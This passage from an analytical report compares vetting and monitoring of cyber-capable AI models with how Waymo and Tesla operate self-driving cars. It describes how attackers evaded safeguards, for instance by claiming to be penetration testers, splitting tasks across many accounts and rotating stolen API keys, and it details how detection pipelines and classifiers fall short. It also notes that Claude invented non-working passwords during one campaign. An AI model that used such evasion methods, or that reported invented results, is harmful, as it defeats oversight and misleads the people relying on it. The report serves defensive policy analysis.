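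OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in credits for its models to help secure open-source software. Both companies are subsidising the defenders whom vetted access is most likely to miss, though credits help only those who have time to use them.

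### The US government's part in choosing users

Glasswing began as a company programme, but Anthropic was soon working with the US government on whom to add. Anthropic expanded the programme in early June after discussions with officials and others, and launched Mythos 5 a week later in collaboration with the government.

Later that month, an export control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June, the government allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the set included more than 100 companies and institutions, but that it was unclear which ones.

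This permission was narrower than Glasswing because it excluded partners abroad. A foreign electricity company could have met every security requirement in early June and still had no access at the end of the month. The government has since lifted the controls on Mythos 5, but the episode showed that a developer's own list of approved users can depend on its government's decisions.

Officials still have a formal role in Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's programme. The company reviews every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government", and says it is working with officials to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and elsewhere. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without needing new approval for current models. Anthropic describes no such joint review for the two lower tiers, and does not explain whether officials can veto an applicant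 or only advise.

Government officials can check applicants against intelligence that companies lack, which is a good reason to involve them in vetting. But a government might also favour domestic firms or allies for reasons unrelated to the risk of misuse. Publishing the grounds for its decisions would help applicants tell whether they were based on that risk, even if some of the evidence had to stay secret.

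Governments can support vetting by testing models, without choosing the customers themselves. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute so that they could test its abilities and safeguards. Such tests help establish how dangerous a model is, and therefore how strictly its users need to be vetted.

### Rejections, errors and removals

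Anthropic and OpenAI have announced how many organisations they admitted at various points and how many flaws those organisations found. Neither publishes how many applicants it rejects, how often it makes mistakes, or how many members it removes. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate g, and the 30% in the earlier example remains an assumption.

A rejection rate alone would not show how well vetting works, because a company could reject hundreds of people and stop very few attackers, or stop most attackers while rejecting few people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, including 20 attackers, and the company rejects 70% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else. It would turn away 14 attackers and 499 legitimate applicants, so about 97% of its rejections would be mistakes. The number of successful appeals would help show how many legitimate applicants the company was turning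 away.

The number of removals is just as hard to interpret. If a company expelled nobody in a year, its members might all be honest, or its monitoring might be as poor as the fentanyl programme's was. A useful report would therefore also give the number of investigations and how each case came to light.

According to a headline on VKTR, a business technology site, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous AI, a restricted model, days after its launch. The headline is thin evidence and gives no details of what the group did. If the report is right, the group reached a model on Anthropic's machines, where the company can close an account.

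The companies could measure directly how well their vetting stops impostors by paying testers to apply under false names, with invented firms and borrowed credentials. They could then publish how many testers got into each tier. They already pay people to attack their filters. A few dozen applications would be enough to distinguish vetting that stops most impostors from vetting that stops hardly any, and the companies could repeat the test whenever they changed the rules.

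## What the developer can see when it runs the model

Vetting happens before a person uses a model, so it depends largely on what applicants reveal about themselves. A developer that runs the model also has a record of what people ask it to do, and can use that record to find attackers who passed the vetting or who use a service that has none. The benefit depends on d, the share of misuse that the developer stops in time.

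### From the request to the ban

Suppose that someone asks a hosted model for a way into a company's mail server. Services differ in detail, but the request typically goes through these steps:

1. The developer's machines identify the account that sent it, along with details such as an email address, a payment method and a network address.
2. A classifier, which is a program trained to sort text into categories, checks the request for signs of harm.
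3. The model answers or refuses.
4. A classifier checks the answer.
5. The developer stores the request and the answer for a time.
6. Software searches the stored records for patterns across many requests and accounts.
7. Investigators read the most suspicious activity and try to work out who is behind it.
8. The developer clears the account, restricts it or closes it. In serious cases it also warns the victims and passes evidence to the authorities.

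Anthropic explained in 2025 that the second check may come before or after the user receives the answer. To search for patterns, it uses a tool called Clio, which groups similar conversations, and a method that summarises individual exchanges and then summarises those summaries.

A classifier must judge a request quickly, with little context. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone repairing the software or someone planning to break into it. Automatic refusal works best for requests that are harmful no matter who sends them. Ambiguous requests need the slower steps, which can stop an attacker from continuing but cannot take back an answer the model has already given.

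Some investigations start outside the developer's systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists tips from partners and public information among its sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts. The inquiry led to a much larger operation promoting a supposed research institute in Israel, with copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia.

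### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

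The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. They also broke the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and spread the tasks over many accounts.

That December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, told the U.S. House of Representatives that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. One of its automated systems raised an alarm, and people began to investigate. Those systems included classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which search for text typical of known malicious software. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

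Neither account gives the campaign's total length. The two periods together imply that the last of those bans came at most about three and a half weeks after the first confirmed attack, but the attackers may have started preparing earlier.

The group's pace also made it easier to notice. At its busiest it sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. A group that worked more slowly might have avoided detection for longer. Claude also slowed the attackers by inventing results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check what it reported. More reliable models will slow attackers less in this way.

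### What developers caught in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In each of the four operations below, the attackers had done damage before the company intervened.

| Attackers | Targets | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records |
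| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | About 50 organisations | Student records from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider alone |
| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

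Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they do not represent ordinary misuse, but they show how little time a developer may have to stop an attack. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Only blocking their requests as they arrived would have protected that company, although a review that finds such an account two weeks later can still protect later victims.

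Account data can also mislead investigators when someone other than the owner is using the account. ShinyHunters affiliates used an API key stolen from one of Anthropic's customers for about three weeks. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. Vetting gives no protection against this, because the developer has vetted only the key's owner. Anthropic's rule that vetted organisations replace their keys at least every seven days would help, since a stolen key would stop working within a week. It would not be enough against malware that stays on the victim's computer, such as one group's software that kept collecting new login sessions after the old ones were reset.

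Some criminals steal keys to try to reach restricted models. A Russian-speaking group tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about 30 other AI companies in four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but none worked.

All but one of the cases involved Anthropic's less restricted models. In the other, someone used a newer model's answers to train an imitation of it. That is encouraging for the safeguards on Fable and the vetting for Mythos. But Fable had been available for only about three months when the period ended, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it had noticed.

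OpenAI's reports this year deal largely with propaganda and fraud. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America that used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents before OpenAI closed its accounts. The operation also ran a fake research centre, and local employees who apparently didn't know about the Russian connection wrote much of its material themselves. OpenAI would have seen little of that work in ChatGPT's logs.

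Closing an account does not stop its owner from opening another. When OpenAI found a group of scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, it banned their existing accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

Google can see more because its security staff track attacks that use other companies' AI as well as its own model, Gemini. In May, Google reported that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this.

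In a case from Google's September report, an intruder used an exposed access token to get into a victim's cloud account, switched on AI services and requested more computer chips to run them. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disrupted several such campaigns by disabling accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from simple requests to teams of AI agents that work with little supervision. Agents send far more requests than a person does, which gives the developer more activity to monitor but also lets an attack finish sooner.

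### Attackers nobody counted

Developers know how many malicious accounts they have closed, but not how many they missed. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Anthropic caught 83% of such accounts if there were 1,000 that year, but only 8% if there were 10,000.

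The accounts a developer catches may also differ from those it misses. In the same study, 67.3% of the banned accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Malware is relatively easy for a classifier to recognise, so the share among all attackers could be much lower.

Outside evidence could narrow the range. Suppose that victims and police, working independently, find 50 attacks in which someone used a particular model, and its developer had already flagged 30 of them. That would suggest the developer detects about 60% of such attacks. The comparison is feasible because outsiders sometimes find the same operations. In July, Microsoft published a report on a method of attacking hotel guests that Anthropic also found in the Russian group's activity. The estimate would probably be too high, because both victims and the developer are more likely to notice clumsy attacks.

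Developers could also pay testers to run imitation attacks through ordinary accounts, then publish how many the monitoring caught and how quickly. They should report speed separately because d depends on it as well as on the detection rate. If an attacker would have done steady harm for ten weeks and the developer closes the account after two, it prevents 80% of that attacker's harm. With a 90% chance of detection, d is 90% of 80%, or 72%. If the attacker does all the damage on the first day, d is close to zero.

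### False alarms among millions of users

Because attackers are rare, monitoring mostly flags innocent people, just as vetting may mostly reject honest applicants. To use invented numbers, if 100 of 10 million accounts were malicious, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would flag 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones.

| | Public service | Vetted programme |
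|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 30 |
| Malicious accounts flagged | 90 | 27 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| Chance that a flagged account is malicious | 0.9% | 73% |

The second column assumes that all 100 attackers apply to the vetted programme and 30% get in, as in the earlier example. If each flagged account takes half an hour to check, checking them all would take about 5,000 hours for the public service, or three people for a year, and less than 20 hours for the vetted programme. If only one attacker had got in, investigators would have only about 11 accounts to check.

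A public service that automatically closed every flagged account would shut out 111 innocent users for each attacker. A second automatic check can reduce the problem. If it clears 99% of the innocent accounts and keeps 90% of the malicious ones, people have to examine 81 attackers and 100 innocent users, but the developer misses 19 attackers instead of ten. The second check has to use different evidence, because a program that repeats the first one's mistakes will not clear any innocent users.

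The 0.1% false-alarm rate in the example applies to whole accounts. A classifier that checks single requests needs a far lower rate, because at 0.1% per request, someone who sends 1,000 innocent requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

Vetting therefore makes monitoring more effective as well as reducing the number of attackers. Investigators can look at every alarm and act sooner. They also know what work each member said it would do, so they can ask why a hospital's security team is scanning a bank. The earlier calculation left this out because it kept d at 60% with or without vetting. If vetting raised d to 80%, the harm remaining under the strict programme would fall from 12% to 6%, and restriction would avoid $9.4 million instead of $8.8 million.

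### Checks that loosen in stages

A developer can check a new use closely at first and relax as evidence builds up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a health service lets an AI system prescribe mild acne creams without a doctor's visit, and loosens its checks in three stages:

- for the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect;
- up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards;
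- after that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The early stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI makes a serious error with one patient in 100, physicians have a 63% chance of seeing at least one such error among the first 100 patients. If they see none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for a mild skin cream but would not be for isotretinoin.

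An AI developer could likewise review all the early sessions of new members of a vetted programme, and later only a sample. It would learn less than the physicians in this example, because an attacker who knows the schedule can behave well until the close checks end. Random reviews that never stop would make that strategy riskier. Both schemes require a record of each decision and an operator who can bring back the stricter checks if the sample turns up a problem.

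### Gaps in the logs

The espionage group's method is hard to counter because splitting up the work spreads out the evidence. One account scans a network, another tests a password and a third sorts through a database, and people do all these things legitimately. To connect the accounts, a developer has to notice something they share, such as a payment card, a network address or a target. Graham told Congress that the group had hidden its connections behind a network it controlled. Investigators still noticed that the operators kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and observed national holidays, but it takes weeks of records to see such a pattern.

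An attacker can also split the work between different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found a Chinese influence operator using more than one AI model, and no single developer's logs would contain the whole operation. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the espionage group's use of Claude. Anthropic has agreements to share technical signs of an attack with other leading developers, who can then search their own logs for the same group.

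Some business customers have contracts under which the developer does not keep their requests or the model's answers. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can go back through the text later. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the espionage campaign, and would have found this much harder without stored records. These contracts also make a customer's API key more valuable to a thief, whose requests would not be stored either.

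Customers have good reasons to want exemptions. A hospital's requests may include patients' records, and a security firm's may describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet. A developer that stores these requests becomes a target for theft. In the example above, reviewers would also look into the conversations of about 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Summaries reduce how much reviewers have to read, and a developer can limit which employees see the full text and delete it after a fixed time. Deleting it sooner protects innocent users but means missing more slow attacks, and developers have to choose a period without knowing how many slow attacks there are.

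### When someone else runs the model

All of this assumes that the developer runs its own service, but developers also sell closed models through other firms' clouds, and anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model.

| Where the model runs | Who can monitor requests | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Requests, answers and account details |
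| A closed model on another firm's cloud | The cloud company, the developer or both, depending on the contract | Whatever the contract allows |
| An open-weight model at a hosting company | The hosting company | Nothing, unless the host passes it on |
| An open-weight model on a private machine | Only the machine's owner | Nothing |

When a closed model runs on another firm's cloud, the cloud company may know who the customer is and how they pay, while the developer knows more about how people misuse the model. Unless they share this information, neither can follow a request through all eight steps. A user banned by one company may also be able to return through the other's service.

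A company that hosts an open-weight model can run classifiers, keep logs and close accounts much as a developer does. But many companies can host the same model, and an attacker can pick the one that checks least. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models from Z.ai and DeepSeek on simulated cyberattacks. It did not use either developer's own service, so neither developer's logs would have contained the attacks. When the DeepSeek model occasionally refused, the testers asked again. On a monitored service, a series of refused requests would be a reason to look at the account.

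When a model runs on a private machine, its developer receives no requests, no account details and no sign that anyone is using it. If the user rents the machine, the rental company knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but it does not normally inspect what runs on them. AISI counts this privacy among the benefits of open-weight models, because a hospital can use one without sending patients' records to anybody. It also means the victims of an attack prepared on such a machine will probably be the first to notice it.

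## Robotaxis run by their maker and cars sold to drivers

Self-driving cars are the closest comparison between a maker that runs its own system and one that sells it, because Waymo and Tesla have similar products. Waymo runs its cars as a taxi service. Tesla sells cars that can steer themselves while the owner watches the road, and since 2025 it has also run a small taxi service.

### How Waymo runs its fleet

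Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars. It had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) and was then offering rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

A passenger orders a Waymo ride through an app, and the trip must stay within an area that the company has mapped in detail. The car navigates with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. When the software can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to remote staff, who reply with information or advice. Some of these staff work as far away as the Philippines, and outsiders do not know how often remote staff intervene (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*).

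In Austin and Atlanta, Uber handles fleet logistics for Waymo, but Waymo remains responsible for how the cars drive. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an issue of the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, reports that Waymo accepts this liability in every market.

In California, Waymo needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where its cars may drive themselves, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may charge fares. These approvals are specific and can be slow. Waymo's map of its Northern California service marks an extension that the DMV approved in November 2025. The CPUC took until August to approve a filing that Waymo first submitted in January (CPUC, 2026).

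California tightened its rules in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Local emergency officials can now declare a temporary restricted zone, according to Sierra Daily News. Driverless cars inside it must leave, and no others may enter.

### What Tesla sells and what it operates

Tesla's basic system, Autopilot, keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic. A more advanced system also changes lanes and responds to traffic signals. Tesla called this system Full Self-Driving (FSD) until early 2024, when it added "Supervised" to the name, according to Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, and Tesla's manual makes the driver responsible for the car's speed and control at all times.

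Some owners do not watch the road. Lambert (2026), in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*, reported that in September 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, drew attention to a video in which a 98-year-old owner admitted this.

Tesla launched its own taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. By October 2026 it operated in six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads in small parts of each city. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that every car in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver, and attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give the California DMV the data it requires from driverless services.

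Tesla also plans to sell individuals its Cybercab, a driverless car with two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Lars Moravy, its vice-president of engineering, said in October that the company was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, starting with a small number to learn about fleet management and ownership. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, doubted that buyers would be able to use them.

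Tesla has priced the Cybercab at about $30,000, plus about $300 a month for the software. But on 3 December Musk told shareholders that Tesla was being "a little bit slow" about selling the car because it has no controls for a person to use (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). He expects Tesla to keep the vast majority of Cybercabs.

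Tesla's plans would let other people own driverless cars, but Tesla would still mostly run them. A Cybercab runs only inside areas that Tesla has set, so a buyer would not decide where it can drive. Tesla also plans to let owners of the ordinary cars it has already sold add them to its managed taxi fleet from the second quarter of 2027. Those cars would drive unsupervised only where the fleet operates.

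| | Waymo taxi | Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | Cybercab sold to an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Waymo | The driver | The buyer |
| Who decides where the system runs | Waymo, within its permits | Mostly the driver | Tesla, within its permits |
| Who watches the road | The software, with advice from remote staff | The driver | The software |
| Who answers for a crash | Waymo | The driver, Tesla or both | Not yet settled |

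### Crash reports and what they leave out

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or driverless systems. Each report includes a short description of what happened, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of the report confidential. Changing Lanes found that Tesla, unlike the other major operators, redacted the whole description in every report about its robotaxis.

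By mid-March 2026, Tesla had reported 15 crashes over about 800,000 miles of paid taxi rides, or one every 53,000 miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The taxis therefore appeared to crash about four times as often, but people do not report every scrape, and some of the 15 crashes may have been another driver's fault. The missing crash descriptions would help settle this.

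Tesla also redacts reports about the cars it sells. In one case, a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company confirmed its driver assistance was on but withheld other information.

Tesla itself knows much more, because the cars it sells send driving data back to the company. By 2019 it had collected more than a billion miles of data from cars with Autopilot, according to Miller, while Waymo had about 10 million. Selling a connected product can therefore give its maker more data than operating a small fleet. Disclosure rules and the company's choices determine what the public learns, whoever owns the car.

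Waymo publishes more than Tesla does. In March 2026, it compared its record with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The record covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver, up to December 2025.

| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 92% fewer |
| An airbag inflated | 83% fewer |
| Any injury | 82% fewer |

Waymo's researchers and the insurer Swiss Re found broadly similar results in earlier peer-reviewed studies. The largest, which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. These are the best data available on any driverless service, though Waymo helped to produce nearly all of them.

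Independent researchers have reservations. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and that outsiders lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes data on crashes and locations. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there are fewer people in its cars to injure. That could explain part of the drop in injuries, but probably much less of the drop in crashes that set off an airbag.

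Deaths are too rare to show firmly whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. In its first 127 million miles, Waymo was involved in two fatal crashes without being directly responsible for either. American drivers average about one death every 80 million miles, or about 1.6 over the same distance. At that rate, the chance of two or more deaths would be 47%, so two deaths are no evidence either way. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would need around two billion miles. Waymo also changes its software often, and Koopman thinks the count should start again after each major update.

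### The school-bus recall

In US vehicle law, a recall is a formal process in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect and repairs it for free. The repair can be a software update. Waymo's December 2025 recall shows how quickly a company can update a fleet it owns.

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had long included a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025 the company deployed software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly determined that they were blocking it, and drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo describes what followed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

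| Date in 2025 | What Waymo did |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Deployed the faulty software widely |
| 22 September | Recorded the first known case through its own monitoring |
| October | Found the cause and wrote a correction |
| 30 October | Decided to send the correction out ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Updated all 3,067 affected cars |
| 2 December | Decided to hold a recall |
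| 10 December | Filed the recall report |

Waymo had repaired every affected car more than three weeks before it filed the report. It did not have to trace or notify any owners, because it owned all the cars. Understanding the problem and writing the correction took longer than the repairs, about six weeks from the first known case. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, but it knew of 12 traffic citations.

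The same central control had also caused the problem, because one update introduced a fault across the whole fleet. An AI developer can similarly make a hosted model worse for all its users overnight. An operator can limit this risk by releasing updates in stages, provided that its monitoring detects a fault before the last stage.

### Violations after the repair

The recall did not end the violations. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district had counted 19 since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo assured it that new software would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directed NHTSA's defects office, then asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered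 its software fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service. An operator's ability to pause its system is of limited use to others if they cannot require the operator to do so.

One later violation had a different cause, an error by a remote agent. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent its remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board. A correction to the car's software would not necessarily have prevented this, because the car had stopped and sent the right query, so Waymo also had to improve the work of its remote staff.

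In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) adds that NHTSA treated the total number of incidents as confidential, and that Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

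Those facts do not show that the update failed. The faulty software was on the road for only about two months, while NHTSA's earlier investigation continued for nearly a year after the repair. If the cars committed ten violations a month for two months before the repair and four a month for six months after it, more than half of the violations would come after the repair, even though the rate had fallen by 60%. Outsiders would need NHTSA to publish violation counts and mileage for each period to judge how well the repair worked.

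### Restricting where the cars drive

An operator can also act before it has a repair. In spring 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but then drive into the water. It had no software correction, so it tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and changed its maps. All affected cars had these changes by 20 April, and Waymo filed its report on 6 May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A carmaker could warn people who had bought its cars, but it would have to rely on them not to drive into floods.

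Waymo used the same approach when its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software and resumed freeway rides later in the year.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It noted that the company had already adopted restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

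Waymo could stop freeway driving in May without waiting for anyone else, which probably prevented some further incidents. It also decided when to start again, and did so too soon. An outside regulator was useful in November because it could set the conditions for a return.

### Tesla's recall of two million cars

Tesla can also send updates to cars it has sold. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly every one it had sold there with Autopilot. NHTSA was concerned that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and that people could use it on unsuitable roads. Tesla's update, which most owners received without visiting a garage, added warnings and checks and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

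In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and NHTSA's tests raised doubts about it. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Waymo could apply its school-bus correction without asking passengers to accept it.

Waymo and Tesla both delivered software to their whole fleets quickly, and in both cases NHTSA later asked whether the software had solved the problem. Waymo had to correct a mistake by its car, while Tesla had to change the behaviour of millions of drivers. Tesla can warn an inattentive driver or switch a feature off, but it cannot watch the road for the driver.

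Software updates cannot replace old parts either. Musk has acknowledged that Teslas with an older computer, Hardware 3, may never drive unsupervised, and the company promised free upgrades to customers who had bought FSD. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that shareholders asked about those upgrades before a results call in October 2026 and that Tesla did not answer. An operator can retire, at its own expense, cars that do not suit its new software.

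### How California stopped Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath one of Cruise's cars. The car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had first shown officials video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this account.

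Two days after the suspension, Cruise withdrew its driverless cars across the United States, although California's order applied only in that state. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month. General Motors closed the business in December 2024.

A regulator could take the cars off the road within about three weeks of the crash because it had only one company to deal with. It could also restrict only part of the service. The freeway order of November 2026 still let Waymo drive on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo again went further than the order required by pausing freeway rides in its other markets.

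US regulators have moved much more slowly on the cars Tesla sells. NHTSA began investigating how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust in October 2024, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency didn't raise the case to an engineering analysis, which is one step short of demanding a recall, until March 2026. Owners could keep using the system in the meantime.

Ownership does not explain all of this difference. Cruise needed a permit to operate without a driver, so the DMV could suspend that permit at once. Tesla's drivers need only an ordinary licence to use FSD, because the law treats them as driving. A state could also require permits for privately owned driverless cars and order their maker to switch off the software remotely. But switching it off would take away a feature that people had paid for, and could leave the owner of a Cybercab with a car that did not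 move. Officials would probably hesitate longer before giving that order than before suspending a taxi service.

The Cruise case also exposed a weakness of central operation. Cruise had the recordings, and the DMV depended on the company to share them. An operator can see more of what goes wrong than anyone else, and has a reason to hide it if the regulator can close its business.

### What Waymo's and Tesla's records can establish

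These cases do not show that a system is safer when its maker runs it. Waymo's cars drive without a human driver on mapped routes, mostly on slower streets, while Tesla's owners supervise a less automated system almost anywhere. The companies also use different sensors, with Tesla relying on cameras alone. Any of these differences could explain a gap in crash rates. Comparing Tesla's taxis with the cars it sells would be better, but Tesla redacts too much information for outsiders to do this.

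Tesla's own plans are more informative. The company has promised for years to sell self-driving cars and would earn money from doing so, yet it intends to start with a managed fleet in areas it chooses. Musk called remote recovery of stuck vehicles "dangerous functionality" to give to everyone. This suggests that Tesla sees a real safety benefit in keeping control while it learns. It also has commercial reasons, because a fleet, unlike a private owner, can spread the costs of cleaning, damage and recovery across many cars.

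A maker can also send updates and data to cars it has sold, so the main advantage of operating the cars itself is control over where, when and whether the system runs. Waymo kept its cars out of bad weather and off freeways when it had no other remedy. Operating the cars also makes it clear who is responsible for a failure.

Responsibility for a crash involving a sold car can take years to settle. In 2019, a man driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida went through a flashing red light and a stop sign, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. A jury decided in August 2025 that the driver was 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla had to pay about $42.5 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, and a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Waymo's passengers don't drive, so a person injured in a crash does not have to establish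 how much of the blame is the passenger's.

A government could make liability equally clear for cars that people own. Changing Lanes proposes that states grant driverless permits only to companies that accept full liability for crashes under their system's control. The main objection is that small companies might be unable to get insurance, leaving the market to the largest. Changing Lanes replies that insurers can price a known liability more easily than the risk of an unpredictable jury award. That is plausible, but a single large award could still ruin a small company, and no US state has tried the rule.

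Central operation has its own dangers. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked intersections where the traffic lights had gone out. Human drivers also make mistakes at such intersections, but they rarely all make the same mistake at once.

### Why AI models are harder to control than cars

A sold Tesla is a poor parallel for an open-weight model. The car stays connected to Tesla, which can update its software or suspend a feature, and the owner cannot easily rewrite that software. This makes it closer to a locked model on a user's own machine, which Shevlane considered possible but difficult. Downloaded weights have no connection to their developer, so evidence that Tesla can repair sold cars does not show that a developer could repair weights it has released. Waymo's record is relevant only to models that the developer hosts.

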